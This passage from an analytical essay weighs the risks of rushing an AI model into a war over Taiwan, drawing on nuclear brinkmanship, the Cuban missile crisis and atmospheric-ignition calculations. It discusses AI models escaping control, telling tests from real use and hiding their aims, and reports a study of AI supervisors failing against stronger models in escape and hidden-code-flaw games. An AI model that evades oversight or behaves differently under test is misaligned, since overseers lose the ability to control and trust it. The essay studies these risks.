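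Checking what the enemy is doing would be harder as well. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence because training it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see. They think limits on military AI in general are unlikely to work, since the same models have civilian and military uses. The Taiwan example is closer to this harder case, because satellites cannot show whether engineers tested a finished model for two weeks or three months.

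Inspectors could check the test records, but they might also learn what the model could do and where it was running. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a country's security. The danger is greater during a war, when an inspector's government might bomb a data center after learning its location.

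War also shortens the time in which states can benefit from cooperating. Abraham and colleagues analyze a many-round version of their game, in which a state that cheats can expect its rival to accelerate from then on. That threat deters cheating best when the states expect to keep playing for a long time and to benefit from cooperating. A government that expects to lose Taiwan within a week has little reason to care whether its rival will accelerate a month from now.

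### Limits that enemies could still agree on

Aschenbrenner thinks it is unrealistic to expect a safety treaty to restrain a close race. If a few months' lead could bring permanent dominance, each side would be strongly tempted to break the treaty in secret and would fear that the other would do so first. This is a serious objection to a general wartime ban on advanced AI, but it is weaker against narrower limits because a side might gain very little by breaking them.

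For example, the two governments could agree to keep AI away from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. The governments could also agree to warn each other if a model escaped, and not to attack the computers that each used to monitor and shut down its own models. None of these agreements would require either side to stop using AI to find ships or plan attacks. Each would be useful even if the governments trusted each other on nothing else, because neither side wins if the other loses control of its model.

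Enemies have kept to limits in wars that were probably worse than this one would be. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but they did not use it against one another's armies. But each could see whether an enemy had used gas and could retaliate in kind. Secretly cutting a month of AI testing is much harder to detect, and retaliating by cutting one's own testing would only add to the danger. Limits on AI would therefore have to rely more on rules that each side wanted to follow anyway, or on actions that the other side could see.

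*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, extends a series of race models to include risks that accumulate over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. A long war might have the same effect if both sides suffered enough near misses. It would be much safer to set up warning channels before the fighting started, while officials could still meet and test them.

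If no agreement is possible, a government has options besides matching the enemy's haste. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand dangerous developments in AI, whether or not it wins the race. It recommends making the country's AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. In a war over Taiwan, that could mean separating important networks, keeping backups that work without AI and practicing how to shut down an infected data center. These measures would not stop a superintelligence that had already overpowered every government, but they could help against less capable systems. Unlike rushing to build an American model, they would not add a second system that might escape.

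## Nuclear brinkmanship as a precedent for sharing a danger with the enemy

Military thinking is relevant to a disaster that would strike both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with the danger of nuclear war for about forty years, and each sometimes increased it on purpose. If that was rational, a government might argue that raising the risk of losing control of AI can be rational too.

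### A threat that leaves something to chance

Neither superpower could convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war over a place like West Berlin, because carrying out the threat would have been suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained that a state could still put pressure on its enemy by creating a risk of accidental war and leaving the enemy to decide how long the risk lasted.

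Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He compared it to two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the other won't believe it, but may well pick up the oars if the first starts rocking the boat.

In the purest version of brinkmanship, a state sets up a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war. The box runs until the enemy meets the state's demands, and nobody can stop it any other way. No government would build one, but the example shows that such a threat works only if the enemy knows about the danger and can end it by giving in.

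A country that would otherwise get its way should give in once the risk of catastrophe from holding out exceeds 1/K, where K is now how many times worse the catastrophe would be than losing the dispute. If K is 100, the threshold is 1%.

Schelling's formulas also show why threatening a small risk of war can be better than threatening certain war. A threat may fail because the enemy misunderstands it or cannot control its own forces. If K is 100 for both sides and the only alternative is to concede, threatening certain war makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 1%, while threatening a 1% risk of war makes sense if the chance of failure is at most 50%.

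### When each side gives in

In a real crisis, both sides can raise the risk of war. Suppose nuclear war would be 10 times as bad as backing down for Country A and 50 times as bad for Country B. The weekly risk of war starts at 0.2% and doubles each week. Each government thinks that in any week it holds out, there is a 20% chance the other will give in.

If s is that chance, holding out for another week makes sense when the week's risk is below

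s / (K − 1 + s)

This is the break-even formula for a country that is certain to lose if it stops. The limit is about 2.2% for Country A and 0.41% for Country B.

| Week | Risk of war that week | Country A (K = 10) | Country B (K = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | Holds out | Holds out |
| 2 | 0.4% | Holds out | Holds out |
| 3 | 0.8% | Holds out | Gives in |
| 4 | 1.6% | Would hold out | |
| 5 | 3.2% | Would give in | |

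Country B backs down after the two countries have run a total risk of about 0.6%. It may have the stronger army, but it cares less than Country A does about the dispute relative to the danger of war. If it wrongly thought that Country A had a 50% chance of giving in each week, it would hold out for a third week and the total risk would rise to 1.4%. Each side also has a reason to look more reckless than it is.

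Military strength plays almost no part in this example, which is a weakness of the basic theory. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), the political scientist Robert Powell built a formal model in which using more force brings more military power to bear but also raises the risk of nuclear war. Powell found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more determined side. When force adds more to the nuclear risk, large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can sometimes manage the trade-off if it can launch a limited conventional attack that would succeed without escalating further than the state wants.

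The length of a war matters too. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, treats nuclear escalation as an accident that becomes more likely the longer the fighting lasts. Evenly matched armies fight longer, so their wars are more dangerous. In Schram's model, the chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n is the rate of nuclear accidents and α sets how quickly conventional wars end. With illustrative values of 0.1 for n and 1 for α, the chance is 2.4% when the sides are even and 0.9% when the defender has a 90% chance of winning. States may therefore act more aggressively to finish a war quickly, and Schram suggests that this helps explain how the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956.

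A quick victory might lower the nuclear danger, which is a real argument for rushing an AI model into a war over Taiwan. But with the same values, raising one side's chance of winning from 50% to 60% lowers the nuclear risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The calculation also leaves out deliberate nuclear attacks, which a sudden defeat might provoke.

### What Kennedy risked over Cuba

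In October 1962, US President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He wanted them removed without a war. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, argued that the missiles did not change the military balance much, because Soviet missiles could already reach the United States from Soviet territory. But Kennedy thought accepting them would badly damage his position at home and abroad.

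Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike. TIME recounts that Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told him a blockade would "lead right into war" and that the Soviets would not respond to an attack on Cuba. The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it could pressure the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, partly because any clash at sea might escalate.

On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The threat therefore worked together with a concession, and people who didn't know about the concession could easily overestimate the threat's effect.

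Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote that Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians looking back, and gives a toll of 100 million deaths if war had come. Nobody could have measured these odds, and it is unclear how much of the risk was of nuclear rather than conventional war.

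If the blockade had added a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, it would have been a terrible gamble. Even if it was certain to succeed as long as war was avoided, it would have been justified only if leaving the missiles in Cuba was at least a third as bad as nuclear war. But some of the danger existed whatever Kennedy did. An air strike might have been riskier, and he feared that backing down would encourage Khrushchev to seize West Berlin. The blockade itself may have added much less than a one-in-three chance of war.

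### Accidents the leaders did not control

Several of the most dangerous moments happened without an order from either leader. On October 27 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot. Kennedy decided against immediate retaliation. The same day another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect it.

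American destroyer crews were also dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain thought war had begun and wanted to use the torpedo, until a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Two nights earlier, a guard at a base in Minnesota had shot at an intruder that was probably a bear. A faulty alarm then sent pilots in Wisconsin running to their nuclear-armed fighters.

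The Soviet Union also had close to 100 short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba, which McNamara learned about only in 1992. An American invasion would have been far more dangerous than its planners realized. But warheads the Americans didn't know about could not deter them, so by hiding these weapons the Soviet Union increased the danger without gaining any leverage.

### Skill or luck

Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy handled the crisis well or was lucky. According to the Harvard Gazette, Sorensen credited statecraft. Arthur Schlesinger, another Kennedy adviser, thought the crisis had shown the world American determination and responsibility. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Richard Walton calls Kennedy's decision to go to the brink irresponsible and unnecessary. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who had wanted an air strike, attributed the peaceful outcome to "plain dumb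 luck".

Michael Dobbs, who wrote a history of the crisis, told an interviewer in Connecticut Public's *On The Brink* (2008) that toward the end Kennedy and Khrushchev "were pretty much on the same side", since both were trying to get out. They seem to have made good use of the control they still had. But by creating the crisis, they had made themselves depend on luck with everyone they didn't control.

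The peaceful ending is weak evidence that the gamble was safe. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the risk of war was equally likely to be 1% or 50%. After the crisis ended peacefully, they should still think there was about a one-in-three chance that the risk had been 50%. Schelling likewise noted that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe. Rendall and colleagues think governments have become complacent in this way about nuclear deterrence. Even a 1% chance of failure each year adds up to about a 50% chance of at least one failure over 70 years.

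In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion, though they accept that the weapons help deter attacks on a country's own territory. A government that used brinkmanship to take territory or change another country's policy would be relying on a much weaker record. The Cuban missile crisis is therefore evidence that brinkmanship can work, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

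### Learning about nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons turned out to threaten both sides in a way their builders had not understood. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring land temperatures well below freezing, an effect they called nuclear winter. If they were right, a country that destroyed all its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack might still starve.

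Scientists soon challenged the early calculations, which used simple models. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans, and found that the cooling would be milder and shorter. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might damage harvests across Asia, but it stayed too low in the atmosphere to do so.

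More recent climate models have revived the concern. Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the world by about 7 to 8°C on average, and that the effects would last more than a decade. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people through famine, and that one between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion.

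Critics mostly dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little would get there to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the simulated area had too few buildings to represent a dense city. Nobody can test this directly, so the range of plausible answers remains wide.

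The worse a shared disaster would be, the less risk of it a government needs to create to make an enemy back down. If nuclear winter raised K from 10 to 100 for both sides, the risk needed would fall from 10% to 1%. Each side could then reduce the risk it created without losing leverage, provided it knew how much K had risen. A government that kept creating a 10% risk out of habit would run ten times the risk it needed.

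The research came 38 years after Hiroshima, when the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads. The superpowers could still act on the findings, because a warhead in a silo does nothing until someone launches it. A government that learned late how dangerous its AI model was might no longer be able to switch it off.

### Whether loss of control could work as a threat

If the United States wanted to use an unfinished AI model in the Taiwan war the way Kennedy used the blockade, China would have to see the danger growing. During the Cuban crisis, Soviet ships met American ones at sea, and the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers sent alert orders without encoding them. Nothing similar would show China that American developers had skipped two and a half months of safety work.

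Schelling pointed out that a state cannot raise the risk of war just by saying that it has done so. It has to take actions that leave everyone less sure of keeping control. Announcing that a model might escape would therefore not be enough, and proving it would raise the same problem as wartime inspections, because Chinese engineers who studied the model would also learn how to defend against it.

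The danger would also have to fall if China gave in. Kennedy lifted the blockade in November 1962, after the missiles had left Cuba. An American government could likewise disconnect a model still under its control, though its commanders might not want to give up a useful weapon. The government could not call back a model that had already escaped.

This makes a large difference to the pressure on China, because danger that remains whatever China does gives it no reason to give in. Suppose China would win if it held out, but the American model created a 5% chance of catastrophe. If giving in removed that danger entirely, China should give in when K is above 20. If giving in only lowered the danger to 4%, K would have to be above about 96.

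In a nuclear crisis, people usually have a last chance to stop. Arkhipov could object to using the torpedo, and Kennedy could decide not to retaliate. People might not have that chance if they lost control of AI. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's suggestion that an AI system that assumed everyone would act rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided in the Cuban missile crisis.

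But taking the decision away from people could also make a threat more believable. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. The study also found some evidence, though inconsistent, that threats backed by an automated launch system worked better than those that left the decision to people.

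The automated threats also had drawbacks for Russia, because they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, which they consider incredibly dangerous. An automated launch system is easier to use as a threat than a model that might escape, because its owner can say what would trigger it. A misaligned model might act at any time, including after the enemy had given in.

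Finally, both sides would have to believe in the danger. After Hiroshima and years of nuclear tests, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. Leaders have no such experience of superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss it as science fiction. If K is 100 for China but its leaders put the risk from an American model at 0.1%, they will not give in. If American officials put the same risk at 5%, they will fear their own threat far more than China does.

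### Why secretly cutting safety work is not brinkmanship

A state could more plausibly use the fear of AI by threatening to sabotage or attack a rival's data centers if the rival pursued superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed this kind of deterrence. The rival would know what it had to stop doing, and people would still decide whether to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that, unlike racing, such deterrence could slow both sides down, but they warn that firing missiles at a data center could lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, though they point to the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a country might take the risk.

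Sharing a danger with the enemy can be a rational way to pressure it, at least when the danger is small and the enemy can end it by backing down. Secretly cutting AI safety work doesn't pressure the enemy, because the enemy cannot respond to a risk it doesn't know about. A government that did this would have to justify the added danger entirely by how much the AI model improved its chance of winning.

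Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system, which, once someone had turned it on, used sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the Soviet leadership, it gave a lower-level officer in a bunker the authority to launch the country's missiles. Because the Soviet government kept the system secret, it did little to frighten the Americans, but it may still have been useful by reassuring Soviet leaders that they could wait before responding to a possible false alarm. An AI model built in a hurry would not offer that reassurance, since its own government would have less reason to trust it.

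## How small the chance must be, and who judges it in wartime

A government that cuts safety work to win a war needs some idea of how large the danger is and how much danger is too much. A few American scientists had to think about both questions during the Second World War, when they wondered whether the atomic bomb they were building might ignite the atmosphere and endanger the whole world.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

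In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, led a group of physicists studying nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, was interested in a bomb that would use the heat from splitting atoms to make light atoms fuse. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Teller noticed the explosion might also fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in seawater, because it would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. If each reaction released enough heat to start more, the fire would spread around the world.

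Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might explode the air or the sea. The conversation prompted Compton's remark, in his 1956 memoir, that he would prefer Nazi slavery to a risk of ending humanity. He wrote that they agreed never to make the bomb unless the calculations showed firmly that this could not happen.

The worry did not last long. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said "I didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work, and further calculations convinced Teller too. By the time of the first test, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, people were joking about the end of the world, and Enrico Fermi was taking bets on it. Still, Harvard Gazette's *Now I have become death, the destroyer of the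 worlds* (2025) quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè, who saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere might be catching fire.

### What the physicists calculated

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in LA-602, a secret report dated August 1946. That was a year after the test, so the report may not match the wartime calculations exactly.

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues assumed a rate that was almost certainly far too high. Even at that rate, they calculated that the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature.

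They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which they found disquieting. If fusion had released 60% more energy than they assumed, gains would have equalled losses at that temperature. But heating enough air to 100 billion degrees would take a bomb far larger than any they were considering. Even with such a bomb, the electrons would lose additional energy through collisions with light, an effect that Compton himself had discovered in the 1920s.

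The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread. They admitted that it might burn in some more complicated way they had not analyzed, and they wanted more work done because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Later work supported their conclusion. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains, and a bomb about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

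### Where three in a million comes from

Many accounts say that Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance of destroying the world. That number rests entirely on a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In Buck's paraphrase, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had proved greater than about three in a million, and the calculated figure came out "slightly less". LA-602 contains no such probability.

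The remark about Nazi slavery has better support, because it appears in Compton's memoir as well as Buck's article. But Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place.

Bethe denied that anyone had ever calculated a probability. When a radiation physicist revived Buck's number in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 the physicist Adrian Kent asked him about the number while working on *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

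Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, but he thinks Compton probably did give it to Buck, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with humanity. If so, the figure is almost no evidence of how likely ignition was, but it suggests how much risk a senior official thought worth taking to get the bomb.

### How strict the limit was

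Kent starts by calculating expected deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 6,900.

The war was killing about 27,000 people a day on average. By this measure, a risk at Compton's limit would have been worth taking if the bomb could be expected to end the war even one day sooner. But the measure leaves out everyone who would never be born. Kent roughly estimates that humanity could have 10^17 future lives if it survived as long as the Earth does, so a three-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 300 billion lives. He admits that many people would reject this way of counting.

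Compton's two remarks are also hard to reconcile. Someone who would rather accept Nazi rule than run any chance of ending humanity would set the limit at zero, not at three in a million. The limit implies he thought a catastrophe was extremely but not infinitely bad. For example, if he expected the bomb to raise the chance of winning by ten percentage points, the break-even formula gives a K of about 33,000.

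The reason for taking the risk had also changed by the time of the test. Germany had surrendered in May 1945, so Nazi slavery was no longer the alternative. A limit on risk that made sense in 1942, when the enemy was Hitler, needed a new justification against Japan, which was already losing.

For AI, people discuss much larger risks. In their model of an AI race, Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance that a system built in haste causes a catastrophe, 50,000 times Compton's limit. The 15% figure is very uncertain, but even the 0.1% risk that a government could accept with a K of 100 is more than 300 times what Compton reportedly would have allowed.

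### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose a careful study puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the study's argument is sound. The full chance is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the study's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

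These numbers are not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Most were probably harmless, but it would be hard to believe that any single argument had less than a one in a billion chance of being wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist, defending the safety of a particle collider, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40.

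American bomb designers made a serious mistake of this kind in 1954. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as five million tons of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tons would, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord argues that the world should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in the ignition calculations, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to be so confident. The designers in 1954 had spent longer on their problem and knew more about fusion than the scientists who made the ignition calculations.

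This warning is fair, but it probably overstates the danger in 1945. Castle Bravo's designers tried to predict the most likely result, whereas LA-602 exaggerated the danger at each step. Many of the possible mistakes would therefore have meant that the bomb was safer than estimated. Even with a 1% chance of a major error, the risk would have been within Compton's limit if such an error gave less than a three-in-10,000 chance of ignition, and Bethe would have put that chance far lower.

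Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though any argument could be wrong. For example, nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two dangers cancel out. They also note that the chance of a mistake matters mainly when the calculated risk is tiny. If a study puts a risk at 10%, a mistake could easily mean that the true figure is lower.

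In the Taiwan example, this is a reason to distrust any very low risk estimate from two weeks of testing. Suppose the testers put the added risk at one in 100,000. If there is a 10% chance that they have missed something important, and a 2% risk of catastrophe if they have, the real risk is about 0.2%. That is about 200 times their estimate and twice the most that a government with a K of 100 could accept.

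### Why nobody can do the same for AI

Bethe could call atmospheric ignition impossible because physicists understood the forces between nuclei and how hot air loses energy. They could assume that nitrogen was far more dangerous than it is and still find that the reaction would die out. No accepted theory relates an AI model's training to its chance of escaping human control. Frontier models can also increasingly tell a test from real use, so unlike nitrogen, they may behave differently when observed.

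Worst-case assumptions don't help much either. If developers assume that a model is hostile, hides its aims during tests and can copy itself across networks, they will conclude that a catastrophe is likely. The closest equivalent to LA-602 would be to assume that the model is hostile and show that it could still do little harm, for instance because it runs on isolated computers. But a government in a hurry wants to remove such limits.

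That leaves expert judgment, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of more than 100. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such numbers. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and seven people died when managers overruled them. Rough estimates are better than none when a decision cannot wait and doing nothing is also a choice, so a minister cannot dismiss the danger just because nobody can calculate it. But a rough estimate cannot show that a risk is below three in a million.

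### The Compton constant

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tries to start calculating the probability that superintelligent AI will escape human control, which it calls the "Compton constant". Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the group, said companies should have to calculate it because "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" (PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*).

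Sources disagree even about the number that inspired the name. Engels and colleagues give Compton's limit as three in 100,000, while *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives it as one in three million. The first is 90 times the second, and neither matches Buck's article.

The group studied a plan in which AI systems that people already trust would supervise slightly stronger ones, which would supervise stronger ones still. To see how well a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, they had language models play four games against each other. In one, a model hid a flaw in a computer program and another tried to find it. In another, a model playing a captive AI tried to escape from a fictional company while another tried to stop it. The researchers then calculated how often a chain of supervisors would succeed against a model strong enough to beat the first supervisor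 about 10 times out of 11 in a general contest.

| Game | Estimated success of supervision |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden player in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape in a role-playing game | 9.4% |

The debate result looks best, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The estimated success rates fell further for even stronger models.

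These figures are far from an estimate of the real danger. The models were playing roles assigned by the researchers, and a third model decided whether the captive had escaped, though describing a clever escape is much easier than carrying one out. The hidden flaws in the code were often obvious to human readers, and the models are well behind those of late 2026. Losing one of these games is very different from losing control of the world, since a real developer would have other defenses. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark has put the danger from highly advanced AI at 90%. If that number comes from calculations like these, it has the same weaknesses. Engels and colleagues call the work a first step and want to repeat it in more realistic settings.

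Even without a reliable number, their paper makes a useful point about how small risks add up. They accumulate with each new system, as they do with each year of nuclear deterrence, so the danger depends on how often people release new systems. If every release carried a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, a country that released four a year would have a 50% chance of losing control within about 17 years. One that released a new system every month would reach the same chance in less than six. A wartime government that speeds up its releases therefore increases the danger in any given year, even if each release is as safe as before.

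### Leaders who gamble for resurrection

Nobody can calculate the risk, so it matters a lot who estimates it. In a war, that would probably be a small group of leaders and advisers whose own futures depend on the outcome.

George Downs and David Rocke described one resulting problem in 1994 as "gambling for resurrection". Suppose a leader can end a losing war now, at a loss of 30 to the country, but would then be removed from office. Fighting on offers a 20% chance of victory, with no loss, and an 80% chance of a defeat with a loss of 100. The country should settle, because fighting on has an expected loss of 80. But the leader is certain to lose office by settling and has a 20% chance of keeping it by fighting on. Once he expects to be removed, a worse defeat does him little further harm. The threat of removal, which may discourage leaders from starting foolish wars, can therefore also encourage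 them to continue one.

A leader in this position also has a motive to believe advisers who say the risk of losing control of an AI model is small.

Psychologists have found that even people with nothing personal at stake take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. In a 1979 paper on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has the larger expected loss, at 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. A cabinet that sees a negotiated peace as a loss may therefore prefer a gamble that is worse on average.

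Prospect theory can also predict caution. Most people in the same study preferred to lose five pounds for certain rather than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, as if they were buying insurance. Kahneman and Tversky thought people tend to give small probabilities too much weight but sometimes ignore very small ones. A cabinet might therefore exaggerate a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe or treat it as zero. The study asked students and university staff to make hypothetical choices about modest sums, so decisions made in a real war would be better evidence.

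### Germany's submarine decision in 1917

On January 9, 1917, Kaiser Wilhelm II approved unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before the Americans could affect the outcome, and he promised that no American soldier would land on the continent.

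The submarines sank even more than Holtzendorff had asked, averaging about 650,000 tons a month over the first five months. But Britain did not make peace. It grew more grain, stretched its supply of flour and began sailing merchant ships in convoys. The United States declared war in April 1917 and had about two million soldiers in France by the end of the war. Although Holtzendorff was right about how much shipping the submarines could sink, his plan failed because he misjudged how Britain would respond, which is the kind of error that Ord and colleagues warn about.

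Hein Goemans argues that rulers of partly repressive states have the most to fear from a modest defeat, and uses Germany in the First World War as evidence. In his account, Germany's leaders expected that a peace without large gains would bring demands for democracy that they could not resist. They therefore kept ambitious war aims even as their prospects worsened, and chose a strategy that might bring complete victory or complete defeat. Germany was defeated, and the Kaiser lost his throne in November 1918.

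Prospect theory also fits, because Germans had expected to win in 1914 and a compromise peace would have felt like a loss. But this is fairly weak support for the theory, since it is easy to find some expectation that makes a decision look like an attempt to avoid a loss.

A simpler explanation is that the German leaders believed a bad forecast. If Holtzendorff had been right, the decision might have been sensible even for a leader with no personal stake in it. The case is consistent with gambling for resurrection but doesn't prove it. The two explanations can reinforce each other, because leaders who needed a complete victory had little reason to look for mistakes in a forecast that predicted one.

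Karl Helfferich, an economist and senior minister, had disputed the navy's figures. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the plan and called it Germany's "last card", but he gave way because the military commanders insisted it was necessary. The estimate of what the weapon would do came from the people who wanted to use it. Something similar could happen in the Taiwan example if a cabinet relied on a safety estimate from the commanders who wanted to use the AI model.

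### Caution has biases of its own

A general could reply that peacetime officials judge the risk no better. People can see the victims of an accident and blame the official who approved the system, but they rarely notice the soldiers who died because it arrived late. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about a vaccine that could kill some children but would prevent a disease that killed more. Many refused it even when it would have reduced total deaths. They seemed to think causing a death was worse than failing to prevent one.

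Official inertia slowed the atomic bomb project itself. Ord describes how Lyman Briggs, who led the American program in its early years, received a British report on how to build a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. The United States spent only about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years, compared with $1.8 billion in the next three. If Germany had been working as hard as the Americans feared, this delay could have been disastrous.

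Scientists can also disagree about what caution means. In 1939 Leo Szilard wanted to keep work on nuclear chain reactions secret, while Fermi wanted to publish. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Ord notes that AI researchers have had the same misunderstanding. Some consider it conservative to assume slow progress, while people who work on safety consider it conservative to assume fast progress.

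The general is right that peacetime judgment isn't neutral, but that doesn't make judgment formed in the middle of a losing war trustworthy. Before a war, officials could work with commanders and safety researchers to set a limit on accident risk and say how it should change if the country faced something worse than losing Taiwan. The Navy's plan to approve wartime exceptions in advance could include such limits as well as looser rules. A cabinet could still override the limit, but it would have to explain what had changed since officials agreed to it in calmer conditions.

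### What secrecy does to mistakes

Secrecy makes any judge less reliable because fewer people can find a mistake. Nobody outside the bomb project could check the ignition calculations, and the government kept LA-602 classified until 1973. Ord observes that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside review than this argument about the fate of the world did. The scientists also wanted the bomb to work, which gave them a reason to accept a reassuring answer.

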